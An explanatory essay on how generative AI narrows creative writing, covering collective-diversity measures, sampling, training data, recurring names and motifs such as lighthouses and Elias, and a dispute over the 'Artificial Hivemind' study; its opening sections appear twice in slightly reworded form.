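# How generative AI narrows creative expression: recurring motifs, collective diversity and what would count as enrichment

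## What homogenisation is and how an AI model produces text

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code in response to a request. The best-known products are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous collections of text which words tend to follow which. People use these chatbots to think up ideas, write first drafts and polish finished ones. Researchers have repeatedly found that each person's work often improves with this help, but different people's work becomes more alike.

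They call the second half of that pattern homogenisation, meaning a fall in the variety of works across many people, compared with what those people would have made without the tool. People repeat one another even without software. If a hundred strangers each wrote a ghost story, many of the stories would probably feature old houses. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, therefore count only the crowding that goes beyond what unaided people show on the same task. Without that human baseline, a lack of variety caused by the task would look like a fault in the model.

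Sameness is sometimes desirable, as in the answers to a sum. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, are mostly worried about the trend, but they grant that some standardisation makes it easier for people to communicate and coordinate. Homogenisation is a problem mainly where variety is part of the aim, as in fiction or brainstorming.

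### Quality, originality and variety

In an invented example, a magazine asks ten writers for a metaphor for time. Working alone, they submit ten different ones, such as a thief, a staircase and a slow leak, and readers rate them 6 out of 10 on average. Ten other writers ask a chatbot, which suggests "time is a river" to each of them, and they all use it. Readers who see one entry each give it a 7. The average rating has risen by one point, but the number of different metaphors has fallen from ten to one.

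Quality is how good a single work is, measured in this example by its rating. Originality also belongs to a single work, but it depends on a comparison with earlier works. Variety, or collective diversity, belongs to the whole group, so you can't find it by inspecting any single entry. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that much of the disagreement over whether AI enriches or impoverishes culture comes from confusing originality with variety. A group of works can have one without the other. Suppose the chatbot had offered "time is a landlord", a phrase nobody had ever printed, and all ten writers had used it. Every entry would be original compared with earlier books, but the pool would contain only one idea. If the writers had used ten different clichés instead, the pool would be varied but unoriginal.

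A writer also can't detect homogenisation by looking only at their own ideas. Youngblood and colleagues describe a comparison in which each participant's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with a non-AI tool, but the ideas across the whole group were less diverse with ChatGPT.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and plotted the answers by meaning. Two clusters stood out, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

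In most real groups some people use the model and others don't. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this mixed case. Let x be the share of people who use the model. Then

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

where H is the average difference between two unaided works, A the average difference between two assisted works, and M the average difference between an unaided work and an assisted one. The three weights are just the chances of drawing each kind of pair. Average quality is simpler, because it moves in a straight line from the unaided average to the assisted one.

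Suppose the magazine's contest drew a large crowd, and the unaided entrants spread evenly over the ten original metaphors. Two unaided entries chosen at random would differ nine times out of ten, so H is 0.9. Two river entries never differ, so A is 0. A river entry always differs from an unaided one, so M is 1.

| Share using the model | Average rating | Chance that two entries differ |
|---|---|---|
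| None | 6.0 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 11 | 6.1 | 0.91 |
| Half | 6.5 | 0.73 |
| 9 in 10 | 6.9 | 0.19 |
| All | 7.0 | 0 |

The small increase in the second row is real, because the first few users add an eleventh metaphor to the pool. The model briefly makes the group more varied, then less varied as more people use it. A trial with a handful of early adopters could easily miss this loss of variety, or even mistake it for a gain.

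A model's answers are seldom word-for-word copies of one another, which makes their sameness harder to spot. Nguyen and colleagues asked people why the stars might be vanishing one by one from the night sky. One person suggested that the world is an illusion whose artist is erasing the stars, another that a huge cloud is drifting across the view, and a third that aliens are draining the stars' energy. Three answers from a language model would each look inventive alone, but all drew on the idea of dark matter: an invisible sheet of it bends the light away, a living sheet of dark-matter-like organisms feeds on the light, or a living wave of it wraps each star in a cocoon.

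### When each person's gain costs the group

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had volunteers write very short stories with or without plot ideas from a model. They liken using these ideas to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by making a certain choice but the group does worse when everyone makes it, as with overfishing.

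Azad and Baten work the idea out as a game. A creator gets some private advantage from using the model: a better slogan, say, than they would have written alone. Against this stands a redundancy cost that grows with the number of other people, X, who use the same model for the same task:

cost = γ × (1 − e^(−XΔ))

Here γ (gamma) is how much the creator values standing out. Δ (delta), the excess crowding, measures from 0 to 1 how much more alike two of the model's outputs are than two works by unaided people. The part in brackets approximates the chance that at least one other user's work overlaps with the creator's in a way that ordinary human convergence wouldn't explain. A rational creator uses the model whenever the advantage is bigger than the loss of distinctiveness.

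Some invented numbers show where this leads. Ten writers can each gain 1 point from using a model, standing out is worth 3 points to each of them, and Δ is 0.05. The first writer to use the model keeps the whole point because nobody else is using it. A writer joining eight others would lose 0.99 points by standing out less, which still leaves a small net gain, so a ninth joins. The tenth would lose 1.09 and stays out. No writer has made a mistake, but the nine users' combined gain is only about 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 if only four had used the model.

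I would not rely on the exact figures, because the game assumes writers know how many others are using the model, and real writers mostly don't.

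## What homogenisation is and how an AI model produces text

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code in response to a request. The best-known products are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which run on large language models. These programs have learned from enormous collections of text which words tend to follow others. People use chatbots to think up ideas, write first drafts and polish finished ones. Researchers have repeatedly found that each person's work often gets better with this help, but different people's work becomes more alike.

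They call the second half of that pattern homogenisation, meaning a fall in the variety of works across many people, compared with what those people would have made without the tool. The comparison matters because people also repeat one another without software. If a hundred strangers each wrote a ghost story, many of the stories would probably feature old houses. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, therefore count only the crowding beyond what unaided people show on the same task. Without that baseline, they would blame the model for similarity caused by a task that leaves little room for variety.

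Homogenisation is a problem mainly where variety is part of the point, as it is in fiction or brainstorming. It isn't a problem when a question has one right answer, as a sum does. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) are mostly worried about the trend, but they grant that some standardisation may make it easier for people to communicate and coordinate.

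### Quality, originality and variety

Suppose a magazine asks ten writers for a metaphor for time. Working alone, they submit ten different ones, such as a thief, a staircase and a slow leak, and readers rate them 6 out of 10 on average. Ten other writers ask a chatbot, which suggests "time is a river" to each of them, and they all accept it. Readers who each see only one entry give it a 7. The average rating has risen by one point, while the number of different metaphors has fallen from ten to one.

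Quality is how good one work is, measured in this example by its rating. Originality is how much one work differs from what came before it. Variety, or collective diversity, is how much the works in a group differ from one another. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that much of the disagreement over whether AI enriches or impoverishes culture comes from confusing originality with variety. Suppose the chatbot had offered "time is a landlord", a phrase nobody had ever printed, and all ten writers had used it. Every entry would be original compared with earlier books, but the group would contain only one idea. If the writers had instead used ten different clichés, the group would be varied but no entry would be original.

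A writer can't detect homogenisation by looking only at their own work. Youngblood and colleagues describe a comparison in which each participant's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with a tool without AI, but ideas across the group were less diverse with ChatGPT.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and plotted the answers by meaning. They formed two main clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

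In most real groups some people use the model and others don't. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this mixed case. Let x be the share of people who use the model. Then

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

where H is the average difference between two unaided works, A the average difference between two assisted works, and M the average difference between an unaided work and an assisted one. The weights are just the chances of drawing each kind of pair. Average quality is simpler: it moves in a straight line from the unaided average to the assisted one.

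Suppose the magazine's contest had a large crowd of entrants, and the unaided ones spread evenly over the ten original metaphors. Two unaided entries would then differ nine times out of ten, so H is 0.9. Two river entries never differ, so A is 0. A river entry always differs from one that uses any of the ten original metaphors, so M is 1.

| Share using the model | Average rating | Chance that two entries differ |
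|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 11 | 6.1 | 0.91 |
| Half | 6.5 | 0.73 |
| 9 in 10 | 6.9 | 0.19 |
| All | 7.0 | 0 |

Variety rises briefly and slightly at 1 in 11 because the first few users of the model add an eleventh metaphor to the pool. The losses come later, so in a case like this, a trial with a handful of early adopters could miss the effect or even mistake it for a gain.

Real answers are seldom word-for-word copies, which makes the sameness harder to spot. Nguyen and colleagues asked people why the stars might be vanishing one by one from the night sky. One person suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing the stars, another that a huge cloud is drifting across the view, and another that aliens are draining the stars' energy. Three answers from a language model would each look inventive on their own, but all of them involved dark matter or something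 like it. In one, an invisible sheet of dark matter bends the light away. In another, a living sheet of dark-matter-like organisms feeds on the light. In the third, a living wave of dark matter wraps each star in a cocoon.

### When each person's gain costs the group

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had volunteers write very short stories with or without plot ideas from a model. They liken the situation to a social dilemma. In a social dilemma such as overfishing, each person does better by making a certain choice, but the group does worse when everyone makes it.

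Azad and Baten work the idea out as a game. A creator gets some private advantage from using the model: a better slogan, say, than they would have written alone. Against this stands a redundancy cost, which grows with the number of other people, X, who use the same model for the same task:

cost = γ × (1 − e^(−XΔ))

Here γ (gamma) is how much the creator values standing out. Δ (delta) is the excess crowding, or how much more alike two of the model's outputs are than works by two unaided people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The part in brackets approximates the chance that at least one other user's work overlaps with the creator's in a way that ordinary human convergence wouldn't explain. A rational creator uses the model whenever the advantage outweighs the disadvantage.

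In an invented example, ten writers can each gain 1 point from using a model, standing out is worth 3 points to each of them, and Δ is 0.05. The first writer to use the model keeps the whole point because nobody else is using it. The ninth would lose 0.99 points by joining the other eight, which is slightly less than the point gained, so the ninth joins. The tenth would lose 1.09 and stays out. None of the writers has made a mistake, but the nine users' combined gain is only about a tenth of a point, compared with 2.3 points if only four had used the model.

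The game assumes that writers know how many others are using the model, but real writers mostly don't. It also assumes that all the losses fall on the writers. For a cover letter or a school essay, γ may be close to zero, in which case everyone uses the model and the loss falls on whoever has to read all the submissions.

Homogenisation comes from many people drawing on one source in the same way, not from AI as such. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) attributes the trade-off to uniform deployment, which designers could change.

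### How a model writes

A language model takes the text so far and gives every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, a probability. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text, calculates new probabilities and picks again. The model produces sonnets and business plans in the same way, and a user's request is the start of the text it continues.

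If the program always took the likeliest word, the same request would produce the same text every time. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. The model first produces a raw score for each word, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the program picks the likeliest word more often, and a high temperature narrows them. The probabilities for "all" below come from Jurafsky and Martin; the last column is calculated by squaring each word's probability and adding up the squares.

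| Temperature | Probability of "all" | Chance that two users get the same word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Homogenisation can happen without copying or contact between users, because two strangers who sample from the same skewed probabilities will often get the same result. Raising the temperature adds variety, but it also lets in more of the vocabulary's long tail of odd words, and at high settings the text stops making sense.

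Ordinary sampling settings don't guarantee variety if the model puts nearly all its probability on one output. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, eight times each, with the temperature set to 1. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers. When asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Researchers use the term mode collapse for this concentration on a few outputs when many would be acceptable.

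### Where the probabilities come from

Training begins with pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely next time. This repeats over a large part of the public web. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published the data and the intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by shorter rounds on more selective material. The result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

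Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** shows the model requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. For the smaller Olmo 3 model that reasons before it replies, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) puts the number of examples at about 2.3 million. Two other AI models wrote them, so one model's habits can pass straight into another.
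- **Preference tuning** uses pairs of answers to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, by people or by another model. Training pushes the model towards the chosen kind. Olmo 3 used about 200,000 pairs at this stage. If the people choosing lean towards familiar text (typicality bias), the model can pick up the lean too.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. Many of the tasks have answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Olmo 3 used roughly 105,000 prompts.

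Post-training is the smaller part of training a model. For the large Olmo 3 model, it took about 9 days, compared with about 47 for everything before it.

Researchers use embeddings to judge whether two texts are alike. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or passage. The numbers work like coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions, on which "sweet" is near "honey" and "candy" and far from "soup". A model learns these positions as a by-product of learning to predict text. Embedding similarity measures how close two texts are on the map. The score should be high for "time is a river" and "the years flow past like a stream", even though they share almost no words.

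### Why this differs from everyone reading the same book

A very large number of people now use very few models. An OpenAI executive said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November 2026 (IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). That October, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together received 91% of web visits to generative AI sites, according to Similarweb figures that exclude phone apps (林, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, 2026).

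Sourati and colleagues think generative AI differs from bestsellers and school curricula in who composes the text. Books and curricula have also put the same material in front of millions of people, and culture survived. Readers absorb a book, mix it with everything else they know and find their own words later, often much later, which adds a lot of variety. A model supplies a finished sentence while the writer is still looking for one.

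It also does so in private. Readers know a famous novel, so a writer who borrows from it can expect them to notice, and may avoid doing so. The ten writers in the magazine's contest had no such warning, because each saw "time is a river" in reply to their own question and could not see the replies the other nine received.

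## The names, settings and images that models repeat

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories by giving each of four models five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times per version. Of these stories, 88.3% contain at least one of the same 11 words.

Three of the words are first names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven are occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor), and the last is "lighthouse". A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the stories, a keeper in 48.1% and an Elias in 26.5%. More than half of the stories by Claude Haiku 4.5 are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". In one story by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Elias has looked after a lighthouse at the edge of the world for forty years, and its lamp is a captured nebula that signals to the stars.

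A motif is a recurring element, such as a name, a setting, an image or a turn of plot. Models repeat motifs at every level, from single words to the shape of a whole story.

### Names and settings

Human writers seldom use these words. In 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, Elias appears 2.7 times per million words, about 900 times less often than in the AI stories. Hamilton and Mimno checked 272,600 amateur stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from ideas that others post. Elias appears in 50 of those stories and Elara in 3. At most 1.4% of the stories contain any of the 11 words.

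That comparison is a little unfair to the models. Each Reddit writer was responding to a particular idea, while the models were told only to "write a story", which might make people repeat themselves too. Hamilton and Mimno mention that more complex prompts produced similar behaviour but give no figures.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested 20 models with more detailed prompts. Each story had to include five items in a fixed order, supplied as pictures or words, and the models wrote in English, Spanish, French and German. On average, a model still gave its most common name to just over a fifth of its named characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the top five names in all four languages, but most of the other common names varied by language and model. Parents' naming habits don't fully explain the repetition. Leo was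 the most common name in both the French stories and the French birth register, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and 0.7% of the births. When a model's usual names are banned, it tends to repeat other names instead.

### Looking for the lighthouse in the training data

An obvious explanation is that the models were trained on many stories about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno could test this for Olmo 3 because its developer published its training data. They trained a classifier to pick out fiction from the web text used in pretraining and from the material used in post-training. The table gives uses per million words in the fiction from each source and in the stories that an Olmo model wrote for the experiment.

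| Word | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Olmo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The words' frequency in the pretraining data can't alone explain the habit, because the fiction there uses them about as rarely as novels do. Post-training seems a more likely source, at least for the names, but only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, or just under 4%, contain any of the 11 words. Olmo uses "Elara" about 60 times as often as it appears in those stories, and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often.

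Those few stories are more concentrated in the later stages of training. The words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of the chosen answers in preference tuning, and 10.9% of the stories in reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that a small amount of late training can have a large effect, but it doesn't prove it, because Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain the model without the 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappeared.

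Many of the other post-training stories are fan fiction about characters from cartoons, video games and Japanese media, and some contain crude jokes or sex. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that if training pushes a model away from copyrighted characters and adult material, a gentle story about a lighthouse keeper may be among the safest examples left. They leave this idea for later work to test.

### Words, openings and rhymes

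Much of the repetition is in small phrases. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Google's Gemma 3 12B with human text. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common in the model's writing, but it is so rare in human text that a modest number of uses gives an enormous ratio. Ordinary phrases are a better test. With small words such as "his" and "against" removed, the sequence "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common in the model's writing.

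Researchers can study this more systematically in poetry because they can vary the form and the subject separately. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, combined 15 forms with 248 subjects, had models turn each combination into requests, and collected 1.1 million poems by sending every request to 16 open-weight models. Asked for a haiku about incarceration, one model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and another, from a different company, with "Cold steel walls confine".

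Each of the 16 models used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one small model from the French company Mistral used it in 65%. Mistral's models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". The models also repeated titles, which the prompts had not asked for. "The Weight of Light" is the title of 1,219 poems by 11 models, and seven of the ten most repeated titles begin with "The Weight of".

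Human poets are fond of light too, so these figures need a comparison. Matthews and Hamilton measured how much of each model's total word use came from its most common 1% of words, leaving out function words such as "the". They did the same for rhyming pairs, and then for 1,442 published poems.

| | 16 models | Published poems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use covered by the top 1% of words | 46–62% | 25% |
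| Share of use covered by the top 1% of rhymes | 31–50% | 12% |

The sizes of the collections may explain some of this gap. Each model wrote around 70,000 poems, and a bigger collection picks up more rare words, so its top 1% contains more words and covers more of the total. The published poems also had a different mix of forms and subjects. Matthews and Hamilton add that poems good enough to be published are a high standard for variety.

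The models can rhyme many more words than they usually do. Even the one with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words and made 9,817 different pairs, counting only rhymes within two lines of each other. The model with the widest range rhymed 6,929 different words. Matthews and Hamilton had at first doubted whether models could really rhyme, because the same few pairs kept coming up. They call the models lazy, meaning that the rarer words and rhymes are available but hardly ever used. Widening the output may therefore require only a different way of choosing rhymes, rather than training the models to produce new ones.

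### Plots

A model can tell the same story again without repeating any phrase. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short Franz Kafka story in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 attempts ended anything like that. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 used a bakery as a landmark.

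Xu and colleagues turned this observation into a score for how unusual a piece of plot is. They cut a story into short segments, go back to an earlier point, and have a model continue from there 20 times. GPT-4 then checks each continuation for an event like the one in the segment. If p(i,j) is the share of continuations from point j that contain an event like segment i, then

score of segment i = −Σ 0.9^j × log p(i,j) ÷ Σ 0.9^j

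with both sums running over all the points j before the segment. If half the continuations contain the event, −log p is 0.7, and if one in 20 does, it is 3.0. The powers of 0.9 give more weight to the early points, because an event that a model produces from the opening alone is especially predictable.

One of the human-written stories they scored begins with a note under the door that reads "DUCK!" Everyone in the building has received one, and the neighbours gather in the corridor. A passage in which the crowd asks why it should care scores 3.0. The ending, in which the last neighbour comes out of a dark room and holds up a note that reads "Goose", scores 13.8.

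Xu and colleagues compared 100 Reddit stories and television plot summaries with plots that GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3 wrote from the same starting points. The human plots scored well above the models' plots, with higher scores indicating less repetition. LLaMA-3's plots also overlapped with GPT-4's. When the researchers scored LLaMA-3's stories against GPT-4's continuations, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for television plots and 1.6 for Reddit stories, while people scored more than 6 points above LLaMA-3.

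But the score inherently favors human stories, because it measures how far a story departs from what a model would write. Human stories could score well and still resemble one another. Both models are also now old.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) address both problems in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They used ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and compared human stories with each other as well as with AI stories. For each comparison, they took three short stories written to the same prompt and determined which of two was closer in plot to the third. Because there were tens of thousands of comparisons, they did this using embeddings of each story's themes, actions and outcomes. The results matched human readers' choices 82% of the time, nearly as often as the readers agreed with each other (86%).

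When a story by a model was compared with one human story and one AI story, the human story was closer to it only 9% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. Even when the story being compared was by a person, the AI story was usually closer, with the other human story closer only 31% of the time.

This makes sense if human stories vary widely and AI stories cluster near the middle of that range. Most human stories would then be closer to an AI story than to another human story picked at random. An AI plot can therefore look human when read alone, even though a hundred AI plots are much more alike than a hundred human ones. The human sample was small, though, with stories of 200 to 300 words on only 44 prompts.

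Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o-mini for 50 stories from each of 236 countries. The Norwegian stories have fjords and forest spirits, and one from Ghana has traditional dances. But in most of the 11,800 stories, the hero lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition, often with a festival. The study tested only one older model, so this pattern may be specific to it.

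### How the stories are built

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) looked at longer fiction. The researchers took 10,272 published short stories, had a model write a prompt from each one, and gave the prompts to five models released in late 2025 or 2026. Another model then answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether it has subplots and whether the narrator comments on the theme. The table lists some of the largest differences. Its last two columns, calculated from the percentages, give the chance that two stories picked at random differ on the feature.

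| Feature | Human stories | AI stories | Two human stories differ | Two AI stories differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Protagonist's choice settles the plot | 46% | 69% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Emotion shown mainly through the body | 38% | 81% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Protagonist morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% | 0.48 | 0.47 |

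AI stories usually convey fear through a tight chest and a cold sweat, while human authors are more likely to write that the character was afraid. Grieving characters in AI stories tend to learn a lesson, which the narrator then states. AI plots follow a single chain of cause and effect, with fewer flashbacks and jumps in time than human plots. The last row of the table shows that a difference in averages doesn't always mean a loss of variety. Protagonists in AI stories are less ambivalent on average than those in human stories, but AI stories vary almost exactly as much on that feature.

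Russell and colleagues picked out these features because they separate the two groups well, so the rest of the 304 would show smaller gaps. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi also wrote stories about half as long as the originals, which leaves less room for subplots. But length can't be the main explanation for the gaps, because a program using only features of the narrative, not style, distinguished human from AI stories just as well when their lengths matched.

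When the narrative features are combined, human stories lie 22% further from their average than AI stories do from theirs. Among the six stories written for each prompt, the human one was the rarest 58% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. The rarest 1% of stories in the test set included 42 by people and 41 by models, although there were five times as many AI stories overall.

### What all models share and what belongs to one family

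Every model in these experiments showed the same broad tendencies. All four models in Hamilton and Mimno's study wrote about lighthouses, and all 16 in Matthews and Hamilton's wrote about light. Russell and colleagues found that the average stories of any two AI models were more similar to each other than the average human story was to any model's average story.

The specific names and words vary much more between models. In the stories Hamilton and Mimno studied, Elias appeared mostly in Gemini's output, where it made up about one in every 93 words. GPT-5.4-Mini used Mara at almost the same rate, and Olmo used Elara. Claude rarely used any of the three names, but it mentioned lighthouses more than any other model. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Paech and colleagues likewise found that models from the same family overuse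 similar phrases, and that these phrases differ between families.

Some of these differences are in the plot. Gossip drives events in 64% of GPT-5.4's stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other models and the human authors. Claude's stories build up less than all the others and often end with an epilogue. Stories by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi are harder to tell apart.

A group whose members used different models would therefore gain some variety. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that two stories by the same model are usually closer in plot than stories by different models. But the gain would probably be larger for names and phrases than for plots. Someone who switched from Gemini to GPT would be likely to get a character named Mara instead of Elias, but there is a good chance the story would still have a single plotline and a narrator who explains what it meant.

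## How sameness is measured, and the dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind" study

It is easy to count a recurring motif, such as lighthouses, but harder to measure how varied a whole pool of writing is. Researchers use several scores, which can give different impressions of the same pool. The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind*, the study in which models kept comparing time to a river, centres on which score to use and what to compare it with.

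Suppose 100 people each submit a metaphor for time. Eighty compare it to a river, ten compare it to a thief, and the last ten each use a metaphor nobody else submits.

### Three scores for one pool

The collision probability is the chance that two entries picked at random use the same metaphor:

collision probability = Σ p²

where p is the share of entries that use a given metaphor, and the sum runs over all the metaphors. The river contributes 0.8², or 0.64, and everything else adds only about 0.01, so the total is about 0.65. One minus this number is the chance that two entries differ, as in the magazine's contest.

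The effective number is the number of equally common metaphors that would give the same spread:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next entry. It comes to 0.87 for this pool, and e^0.87 is about 2.4. The pool contains 12 different metaphors but is only about as varied as a pool with two or three equally common metaphors.

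For both of these scores, someone has to decide which entries use the same metaphor, and that is slow work with thousands of texts. Mean pairwise embedding similarity avoids the problem. A program turns each entry into an embedding and calculates the cosine of the angle between every two embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The pool's score is the average over all 4,950 pairs of entries. If 65% of the pairs share a metaphor and score 0.85, and the other 35% score 0.70, the average is 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.70, or about 0.80.

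The table compares this pool with three others, using the same two similarity values.

| Pool of 100 entries | Collision probability | Effective number | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 river, 10 thief, 10 used once | 0.65 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| 80 river, 10 thief, 10 staircase | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.80 |
| 60 river, 40 weaver | 0.52 | 2.0 | 0.78 |
| 100 different metaphors | 0.01 | 100 | 0.70 |

The collision probability is not very sensitive to rare ideas. If the ten people with a metaphor of their own all switched to a staircase, the pool would shrink from 12 metaphors to three, but the collision probability would rise by only 0.01. The effective number would fall more, from 2.4 to 1.9. But it doesn't show how the entries are distributed, since it is about 2 both when one metaphor takes 80% of the entries and when two metaphors split them 60 to 40.

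Mean similarity leaves out the most information. In this example it can't go below 0.70, so even 100 different metaphors get a score that suggests heavy repetition. The same score of 0.80 could come from one very popular idea and a few rare ones, or from many different ideas written in much the same style.

### What Jiang and colleagues measured

Jiang and colleagues wanted to test models on questions that people really ask. They had GPT-4o go through WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and pick out the questions with more than one good answer. This left 26,070 questions, including requests for a joke about electric vehicles and a motto for a social media page. Each model in the test answered the same 100 of these questions, 50 times each.

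The questions do seem to be open-ended. Three people judged each question in a sample of 100, and for 89 of the questions, a majority said there could be several equally valid answers. About a third of the individual judgements were that a question had more than 20 such answers.

The models' answers were still much alike. The researchers averaged the similarity of the 50 answers each model gave to each question, and the average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

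Rewording a question made the answers only slightly less similar. For 30 of the questions, Jiang and colleagues had a model write four paraphrases. Pairs of answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to different wordings of the same question. The models' answers also varied only slightly more when a question was more open. The average similarity was 0.80 for questions that at least one judge thought had more than 20 good answers, and 0.84 for the rest.

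They also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each question and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own way of answering, they would all have come from one.

To show that these scores were high, Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to different questions. That similarity was only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes a score of 0.8 look very high.

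### One river, and no weaver to speak of

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged both the picture of the time metaphors and the meaning of the scores. They collected new answers from 15 mostly newer models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Jiang and colleagues gave them the original answers of 43 models.

The original plot, with its river and weaver clusters, reduces embeddings from hundreds of dimensions to two, which removes most of the differences between answers. Even the two dimensions that capture the most variation among the 43 models' answers capture only 18% to 19% of it.

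Schaeffer and colleagues looked for clusters without flattening the data. One method found more than 40 in the original answers, two others found four and five, and some deliberately coarse settings returned two. The count depends mostly on the method, which weakens it as evidence.

Reading the answers is a better test. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record everything each answer compared time to. To check the labels, a separate copy of the model labelled 100 answers from each collection without seeing the first labels. Its main label was among the original labels for all 100 of the new answers and 96 of the old ones.

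| What time is compared to | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers contain several metaphors, so they count in more than one row. In the original answers, the river is by far the most common metaphor, followed by many rare alternatives, and the weaver is not among the top two.

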